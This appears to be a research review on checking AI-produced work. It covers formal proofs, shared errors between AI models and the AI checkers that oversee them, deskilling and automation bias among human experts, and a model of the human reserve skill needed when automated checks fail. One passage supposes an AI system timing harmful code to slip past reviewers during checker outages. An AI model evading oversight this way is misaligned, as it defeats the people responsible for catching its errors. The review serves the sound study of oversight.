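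Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. A label such as "checked in Lean" can also mislead. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

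People had to read only a short part of the Riemann proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the twenty-odd lines that state what Alpöge proved about the Riemann hypothesis and some related functions. In two of the related statements, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the claim false. Readers have to notice details this small, but twenty lines are far easier to check than 17 million. The definitions behind the main statement come from Mathlib, where experts had reviewed them before the proof existed.

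Few safety questions can be stated this way. A regulator might want proof that a model will never help a novice build a weapon. To write that in Lean, someone would have to define what counts as help and describe how a novice might use every possible answer. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that a program never reads a forbidden part of a computer's memory, provided the computer behaves as their description assumes. But the more precisely they define "safe", the more someone has to judge whether the definition still covers the harms people care about, which takes much the same expertise as evaluating the system directly.

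Where formal proof is not available, evaluators must use weaker evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), ranks the alternatives from executable tests and physical experiments down to human judgement and, at the bottom, a model's own opinion. Developers often leave out even the evidence they could easily supply. Of 24 automated research systems in the survey, 83 percent came with public code, but only 38 percent with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce their results.

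### Certainty and understanding

People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a human-readable account being written by Rubinstein (2026), who also ran a separate check of the Lean files. Two days after the release, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes a similar race to understand OpenAI's October proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

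People took a more active part in another result from November. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solves a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three researchers credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

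This is the traditional asymmetry between checking and producing. The researchers had to be specialists to confirm that the idea worked, but they did not have to find it themselves, which the field had failed to do for decades. They also produced an account that others can learn from, question and adapt. Checking the Riemann certificate required much less mathematical expertise and gave more certainty, but the certificate does not help a reader see why the hypothesis is true.

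Being certain that a theorem is true may be enough, but a safety evaluator more often needs to understand the argument for a system's safety as well. The system will have new users and run under new conditions, and the evaluator has to judge which of the argument's assumptions will still hold.

AI can also make formal checking available to more people. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can now use a leading AI model to turn their own papers into Lean proofs. They need less programming skill than before, but a dependable checker may leave them with less practice at finding errors themselves.

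### When the checker makes the same mistake

Critiques, debates and AI judges have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. If one model checks another and both make the same mistake, the checker will approve it, and their agreement will make people more confident in a wrong answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) set out the mathematics in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

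p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The table applies the formula to 1,000 false claims and two equally accurate models.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 20 |

An organisation that assumed its models were independent would expect 10 errors to get through, but the true number could be 42. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove 9 of those 42 errors, while halving each model's error rate would remove 22.

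The two correlations in the table come from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models from five families on simple true-or-false claims, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Choosing two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. Buying the checker from a different company therefore gives less protection than one might expect. Using probes instead of the models' written answers reduced joint errors from about 13 to 9 percent, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were just as correlated.

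As models improve, AI checkers may become more likely to share the mistakes of the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as did models that shared a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities grew. People would then rely on AI checkers most when the checkers added the least independent information. Adding more checkers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

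The overlap between models' errors varies by task, however. On the easy image questions in *HumanVQA*, different models mostly failed on different questions, so a second model would have caught many of the first one's errors. Each model's error rate also matters, because two highly accurate models with correlated errors may still let fewer mistakes through than two poor models with independent ones.

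Evaluators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. But the test misses errors where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The models people would most want to use rarely contradict themselves, so the test finds few of their mistakes.

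Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored up to 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. So an evaluator moving into an unfamiliar subject would still need people who could work out some of the right answers without relying on the models.

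## What routine use of AI does to the skills of practising experts

Evaluators have to find errors themselves when no proof checker applies and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Some researchers worry that experts who use AI every day get worse at finding errors. The studies they cite measure three effects that are easy to confuse.

Suppose three programmers each approve AI-written code that contains a security hole. Ana would once have spotted the hole, but she has not written such code for years and has forgotten what to look for. Ben learned to program with an AI assistant and never learned what to look for. Chloe knows what such a hole looks like, but the AI reported that the code was safe and she did not look closely. Ana has lost a skill and Ben never acquired it, so both are cases of deskilling. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, notes that medical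 writers call Ben's problem "never-skilling". Chloe shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, even when one has the skill to catch the error.

Ana may need only a refresher course, while Ben needs training from the start. Chloe might have caught the hole if she had had to write down her own verdict before seeing the AI's. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to test people without AI and compare their results with their own earlier performance or with the results of similar people who did not use AI.

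### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced AI as part of a trial. Some examinations were still unaided after the introduction because the clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients'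 age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

The study uses the right kind of measure, but its circumstances make it hard to tell what caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The rate also fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those clinics had just had an unusually good quarter. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men, and nobody has explained the difference.

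Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because these doctors had decades of practice and the number of unaided examinations they did fell by less than a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, they are more like Chloe on a day when the AI is switched off than like Ana.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI and 22.4 percent on days without it, so the AI seems to help. But before the AI was introduced they had found them in 28.4 percent, more than they later did with it, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if regular use of AI lowers performance on days without it, many randomised trials have overstated the benefit of the tools.

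A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
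|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the six experienced doctors improved and three got worse.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors did their unaided work during a period when AI was available on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after it had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors, whom the AI did not help, may also have paid little attention to it, which would have made them unlikely to come to depend on it. The trial does not rule out a real loss either, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors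 includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result at a single Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In 4,712 examinations, matched so that patients with and without AI were comparable, unaided detection did not decline over time. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill here too. Replying to critics in *Reply to Henry and East*, the team wrote that studies of this question differ too much in length, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

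All three results are consistent with the idea that AI mainly changes how hard doctors look when it is switched off, and that this effect fades after the tool is removed. They are also consistent with the Polish decline having come from the rush of patients. None of them shows that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find growths. But even a temporary decline matters for oversight, because an overseer has to take over as soon as the AI fails, without weeks to recover first.

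### Skills left unused for years

Better evidence of forgetting comes from older forms of automation, which people have used for longer. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is close to Ana's case, though it concerns one group of accountants.

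In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Recognising a failed instrument has more in common with evaluating AI than steering does. The experiment did not follow pilots over the years, so it cannot show how good each of them used to be.

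### People who learn with AI

Several randomised experiments have tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers a task that required a programming library they did not know. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. Lenharo reports that the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average.

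The engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the engineers chose how to use it, and people who ask about concepts may be better learners anyway. The quiz also came right after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. And because the library was new to everyone, the experiment tested how well people acquire new skills, so it cannot show that experts lose the skills they already have.

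*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would give them answers, some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, and some without AI. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than the students who had practised without it, while the tutor group did about as well as them.

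The guided tutor therefore avoided the harm. It greatly improved students' scores during practice, but did not measurably improve what they could do alone. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools taught mathematics very well.

People may perform worse after using AI partly because they try less hard, not only because they have lost ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited adults online to solve fraction problems, gave some of them access to GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of those problems and skipped 20 percent. People who had worked without AI throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

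That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, excluded people who failed a test of basic fractions given before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among the AI users, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The two groups had done about equally well on the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

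All this happened in about 15 minutes, too little time for anyone to forget how to add fractions. Participants missed some practice, but they may also have got used to immediate answers and become less willing to work without them. They were paid the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. A doctor or a safety tester has stronger reasons to keep trying, so the effect on professionals could be smaller.

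*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, before and after a period in which they could ask it for help. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse afterwards. A company that makes AI help available at every step may therefore encourage the kind of use that teaches people least.

### Novices who kept what they learned

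People can also learn from AI help. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up ways of communicating that the best agents used.

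Tsipursky's explanation is that an agent who edits a suggested reply immediately sees how the customer reacts and can apply the lesson in the next conversation, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. This is plausible, but no experiment has directly compared the two situations. The outages are also weaker evidence than a planned test without AI. If the explanation is right, it matters for evaluators because they often get no such feedback. A reviewer who approves faulty code may not hear about the fault for months, or ever.

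People with very different levels of skill can produce the same finished work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that enforces no limits on AI, and checked which of them went on to two international contests that supervise entrants in person and prohibit AI. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admitted programmers who used AI to support their practice and kept out those who used it to replace practice. Although the data are observational, they support the precaution of also testing evaluators without AI when hiring them on the strength of AI-assisted work.

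Nobody yet knows how large these effects are across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage data covers millions of people but shows what they produce rather than what they learn. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that early studies of AI use do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using it.

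### Accepting wrong advice

People can miss an AI's errors without having lost any skill. In another experiment that Tsipursky describes, 758 management consultants did realistic tasks with or without AI. Those with AI worked better and faster on 18 tasks that suited it. On a problem that the researchers had chosen because the AI would handle it badly, they were about a fifth less likely to find the right answer than those without AI, although their own skills had not declined during the experiment.

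Teaching people about AI does not reliably stop them from relying on it when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, describes an experiment in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. In another experiment, the accuracy of people reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measured how much deliberately misleading advice swayed people's judgement. In a task about art, the advice reduced non-experts' accuracy from 51 to 34 percent. In a dermatology task, professionals' accuracy fell less, from 51 to 44 percent. Professionals kept their initially correct answers about 85 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for non-experts. The tasks differed, so expertise may not fully explain these gaps.

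When the professionals had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent in the art task. In the art task, the people who best resisted bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. Some of them were probably just stubborn, which protects evaluators from a misleading AI but also makes them ignore a reliable one. Doctors may also have ignored good advice in a trial that Sánchez reviews. They scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

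To separate skill from general suspicion, researchers need to count false alarms as well as errors caught. The sensitivity index, d′, combines the two:

d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged).

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means a reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work at all. The figures below are invented.

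| Reviewer | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| After, if more trusting | 60% | 7% | 1.7 |
| After, if less skilled | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |

In both of the later cases, the reviewer misses twice as many faults as before. The more trusting reviewer can still tell good work from bad and mainly needs to object more readily. If the less skilled reviewer objected more often, they would catch more faults but also reject much more of the good work.

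The adenoma detection rate counts only successes, so it cannot separate how well doctors spot growths from how readily they remove them. To help tell these apart, researchers could also count the harmless growths that doctors remove. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors remove 11 to 39 percent more of these when they use AI, so the tools seem to make doctors readier to act as well as better at spotting growths. If doctors become more cautious again when the AI is off, their detection rate would fall even though they could spot growths as well as before.

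People's confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52 to 96 percent. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, the share who believed their answer was correct was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than thought it was correct.

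The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were not all the same people each time, and there was no comparison group without AI. Confidence was self-reported, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. People are often overconfident about hard mathematics problems even without AI. The results are a reason not to rely only on evaluators' own ratings of how well they can check AI work, but they do not show that AI made anyone worse at checking.

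### What the Swedish mammography trial measured

In the largest trial of AI in breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, which can seem to refute fears of deskilling. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44 percent less reading work in the AI group. In the final results, published in 2026, radiologists caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. False alarms and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI.

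This is strong evidence that radiologists find more cancers with AI. The trial did not test whether radiologists who had worked with AI could still read scans as well without it. Their unaided skill could have improved, held steady or declined, and the results would have looked the same as long as the AI made up for any decline.

The standard group cannot fill this gap because it shows how well radiologists read without AI during the trial, not how well the same radiologists read before they had used it. If some radiologists worked in both groups, using AI may have affected their unaided reading, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened in colonoscopy trials. The reduced workload also means that radiologists read fewer scans and get less practice, unless hospitals use the time saved for more reading.

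A health service could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange for finding more cancers. But it would still need people who notice if the AI starts to miss a certain kind of tumour. The trial did not measure whether AI-assisted radiologists would notice this.

### Remedies for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers of AI agents should take the needs of human overseers as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They write that developers and the organisations that use agents now mostly leave it to users to stay alert and keep their skills.

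To counter automation bias, they propose that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, as Chloe might have done. An agent could also stop before a consequential step and ask for a specific check, or present a finished unit of work for review instead of many small requests. To keep their skills, overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, as rules for pilots and reactor operators already require. Breaks and shifts would help with fatigue. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval.

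These proposals come from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and some are new. Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on people who oversee agents. Evidence from related tasks is mixed. The guided tutor in Bastani's experiment prevented harm to learning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts meant to make people think harder as they looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. People's judgements were generally less accurate when the work contained errors, and most of the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users like systems less when those systems make them rely less on AI.

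Another of their proposals is to measure error detection directly. An organisation would plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many the overseer catches. Overseers who miss too many would take a break, rotate to other work or retrain. This can reveal a decline before a real error gets through, but an organisation would need about 80 planted errors before the decline and 80 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 percent. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge employees' performance.

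### From doctors and students to evaluators of AI

None of these studies tested the people who evaluate AI models before release or judge companies' safety cases. The closest subjects were engineers diagnosing faults in code and people looking for errors in AI-written plans. How far the results apply to AI oversight depends on the effect.

Automation bias is probably the finding that applies best to AI oversight. It appeared among consultants, doctors and non-experts doing very different tasks, and it can occur without long exposure to AI. Even on the first day of using AI to summarise a model's behaviour, a safety tester could miss what the summary leaves out. The experiments on learning are also relevant to new evaluators, especially those who let AI write their tests and analyse the results. But these experiments suggest that how much people learn depends on how they use AI, so they do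 not show that a generation trained with AI must be less competent.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that experienced evaluators will lose skills they already have. The colonoscopy studies disagree. Also, unlike colonoscopy, evaluation involves tasks that change with each new model, which could keep some skills in use.

The same change could make an evaluator's skills inadequate even if they forgot nothing. Germenis describes something similar in medicine, where genetic and computational methods regroup diseases, so a doctor who has kept every skill learned in training can find that those skills no longer fit the way patients are classified. An expert in testing chatbots might be in the same position when companies start to release teams of agents. Practising the old tests without AI would maintain the expert's old skill but would not make it adequate for testing those teams.

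An organisation that employs evaluators could find out much of this for itself. Gan and Gan propose introducing an AI checking tool to teams in random order, so that at any time some teams have used it for longer than others. Researchers would test every team on comparable cases, with the tool turned off. Because the order is random, a general rise in workload like the one in Poland would affect teams with and without the tool alike, so researchers would not mistake it for an effect of AI. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether practice prevents any decline. The main obstacle is likely to be the number of teams. A single regulator or AI company may have too few to detect anything but a large effect, so several would probably have to run the experiment together.

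## How much unaided skill an organisation needs when its automated checks fail

An organisation that relies on an automated checker has to decide how much unaided skill its staff should keep in case the checker fails. Gan and Gan offer a mathematical model for making this decision. Their example is a company that uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Its staff review every change, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. Then the analysis service goes down, or the software changes in a way it can't handle. The code still compiles, so work continues. Under company policy, experienced staff are now supposed to review the changes unaided, but nobody has tested whether they still can.

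### How evidence adds up

The model measures skill with the sensitivity index, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer flags. We can picture a reviewer giving every item a suspicion score. Faulty items score higher on average, but the scores vary, so some sound items score higher than some faulty ones. The index is the distance between the average scores of faulty and sound items, in standard deviations.

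A second, independent source of evidence makes the combined score less noisy, because random errors in the two sources partly cancel out. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, adds up across independent sources. Since d′² is proportional to precision, it adds up too:

d′² in total = d′² from general evidence + d′² from trained skill + d′² from the checker.

Suppose people without special training have a d′² of 0.25 and training has added 2.46. Without the automated checker, the staff have a d′² of 2.71, or a d′ of about 1.65. If they flag 5 percent of sound changes, they catch 50 percent of faulty ones. A checker that adds 6.25 raises d′² to 8.96 and the share of faulty changes caught to 91.1 percent.

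The sum is valid only if the sources are independent. If the staff and the checker rely on the same incorrect reference document, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the formula will overstate how many they catch together.

### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Extra evidence helps less when a reviewer already has a lot of it. For the staff in the example, one more unit of skill raises detection from 50 to 61 percent if they work alone, from 91.1 to 93.5 percent with their checker, and only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a much better checker that adds 16 units. Practice costs the same in all three cases, so an organisation gains less from paying for practice when its checker is better.

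This reasoning fails in some circumstances. Under a very strict limit on false alarms, reviewers may flag only items that look extremely suspicious. Weak evidence then almost never leads them to flag anything, and extra evidence becomes more valuable as it brings faulty items closer to the threshold. Gan and Gan show that extra skill loses value as the checker improves whenever

d′² − a·d′ + 1 > 0,

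where a is z(1 − false-alarm rate). This is true for every d′ if a is below 2, which means a false-alarm rate above 2.28 percent. At a rate of 1 percent it fails over the range where reviewers and checker together catch between 3.9 and 28.5 percent of errors. Even under strict limits, better checkers lower the value of skill if they already catch half of all errors when working with untrained people.

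If people's skill matters only when the automated checker fails, and doesn't improve detection while it works, a better checker does not by itself make that skill less valuable. A checker that fails less often might. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a firm that gives workers hands-on tasks the AI would do faster, because their skill will matter when the AI fails. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, for example by producing results that only an expert can interpret.

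### A simulated outage

To see how large the effect could be, Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period, and each organisation chooses how much to spend on formal training and how much routine work to leave for people to practise on. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, and outages last about eight periods on average. The table shows what happens when an outage follows a long spell without one. Staff flag 5 percent of sound work throughout.

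| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | At the start of an outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with invented parameters, and no real organisation has shown this pattern. The staff with the best checker start the outage little better than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6 percent of errors. The organisation begins to rebuild their skill at once, and after ten periods they are about 6 percentage points behind the staff with the weakest checker. A period could be a month or a year, and the delay is much more serious if it is a year.

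Each organisation in the simulation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. Giving up practice is still its best choice overall because outages are uncommon. An organisation that bore only part of the harm would keep even less skill. Over a long history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During outages, the one with the best checker misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other.

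This trade-off depends on errors being no more common during outages than at other times. A single software update might both disable the checker and introduce new faults. An attacker could wait for an outage after a long quiet spell, when staff who normally use the best checker miss 78.5 percent of errors. An AI system trying to get harmful code past its reviewers could do the same, although the simulation includes neither kind of opponent.

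The organisations recover because, like institution A in the earlier example, they can retrain just as easily no matter how few skilled people remain. The simulation therefore shows how sensible decisions can erode verification capacity, but not whether that loss could become a governance trap.

How often a checker is available is also a poor guide to how ready people are to replace it. Two checkers may both be down a fifth of the time, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones. In the simulation, long outages make an organisation more willing to pay for skill once an outage has begun, because the checker will probably still be down next period, but less willing to pay while the checker is working.

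### Skill for the time before help arrives

Retraining people after the checker fails does not protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to meet the organisation's target, lose 10 percent of their skill per period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. They have to make the first four decisions, starting when the outage begins, with the skill they already have.

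| Time since the outage began | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly enough skill falls short after one period. To have enough for all four decisions, it needs 1/0.9³ = 1.372. If q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training helps, the general rule is

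starting skill = required skill / q^(L − 1).

The reserve needed rises quickly as training takes longer. If training took twelve periods instead of four, staff would need to start with about 3.2 times the required skill. They need a smaller reserve if training is already under way. If the trainees who finish each period add 0.1, they replace exactly what the others lose, and a starting level of 1 is enough. The reserve could also be smaller if checking by hand during the outage kept up staff's skill, or if the outage ended sooner.

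The skill an organisation needs depends on the share of errors it wants to catch. To catch 90 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, reviewers need a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. The required skill is the square of this minus the 0.25 that untrained people have, which gives 8.31, or 3.4 times the skill in the middle organisation. If skill fades by 10 percent a period and training takes four periods, the organisation needs a skill of 11.4 when the outage starts.

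Requiring a modest minimum of skill can be much cheaper. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors without the checker. The organisations with the weakest and middle checkers already keep that much, so they would pay nothing extra. The organisation with the best checker would see its costs rise by about 15 percent, but it would still spend less in total than the other two because the checker's savings would cover the increase. However, it has no reason to keep the extra skill if it cares only about its average losses.

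An organisation that sets a minimum skill level also doesn't have to estimate how often rare outages will happen. That minimum is still enough if an attacker chooses when to strike, provided the errors are of the kind the organisation prepared for. But an attacker could use a different kind of error, or submit more work than people can inspect.

### Getting by with less skill

An organisation can use a second automated checker as a backup, as well as people. If the organisation with the best checker kept the weakest one as a spare, its staff would catch about 53 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5 percent, without any more practice. The spare has to keep working when the main checker fails, so it should not depend on the same supplier or data centre. It also needs to make different mistakes from the main checker, which is hard to ensure if both are AI models.

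Reviewers can also flag more of the work. If the staff with the best checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent during an outage, they would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start. The middle organisation would go from 50.0 to 78.9 percent. But for every 1,000 sound changes, reviewers would wrongly hold back 200 instead of 50, and someone would have to re-examine or delay those changes. This may be acceptable for a few days but not for a year. Accepting the higher rate lowers the skill needed to catch 90 percent of errors from 8.31 to 4.26, but does not eliminate it.

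Suspending the service extends the same idea by holding back everything. An organisation may need no human reserve if it can safely stop making changes until the checker works again, or if it can bring in outside experts before its next important decision. A software company can often postpone a new feature but not an urgent security fix, so a plan that relies on stopping needs to identify which decisions can wait. Gan and Gan say they are not arguing that people should do as much of the work as possible.

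### Measuring skill with planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to monitor overseers. An organisation could also use planted errors to estimate most of these quantities, by testing staff on a mix of faulty and sound work, with and without the checker. Their d′² without the checker measures their unaided skill, and the increase in d′² with the checker measures how much it adds.

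Testing the checker alone on the same cases can reveal automation bias. If staff used all of the checker's evidence, and that evidence was independent of their own, it would add its own d′² to theirs. If the checker scores 6.25 alone but adds only 4 when staff use it, they may be deferring to it when they should know better, or they and the checker may be catching the same errors. Some of the shortfall could also arise because the checker reports only "pass" or "fail" and not how suspicious each item is. If the checker's own score falls when the organisation repeats the test on recent work, the checker has started to fail, even if nobody has noticed an outage.

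The organisation would estimate how fast skill fades by retesting the same people after different amounts of practice and training. Training records would show how long new staff take to become competent. The main difficulty is having enough cases to detect small changes in skill. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′² for the middle organisation is about 0.8, which is small enough to distinguish its total of 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90 percent of errors. But its staff would lose only about 0.37 in one period without practice, which a single test could easily miss. To detect that loss, the organisation would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or combine results from many people.

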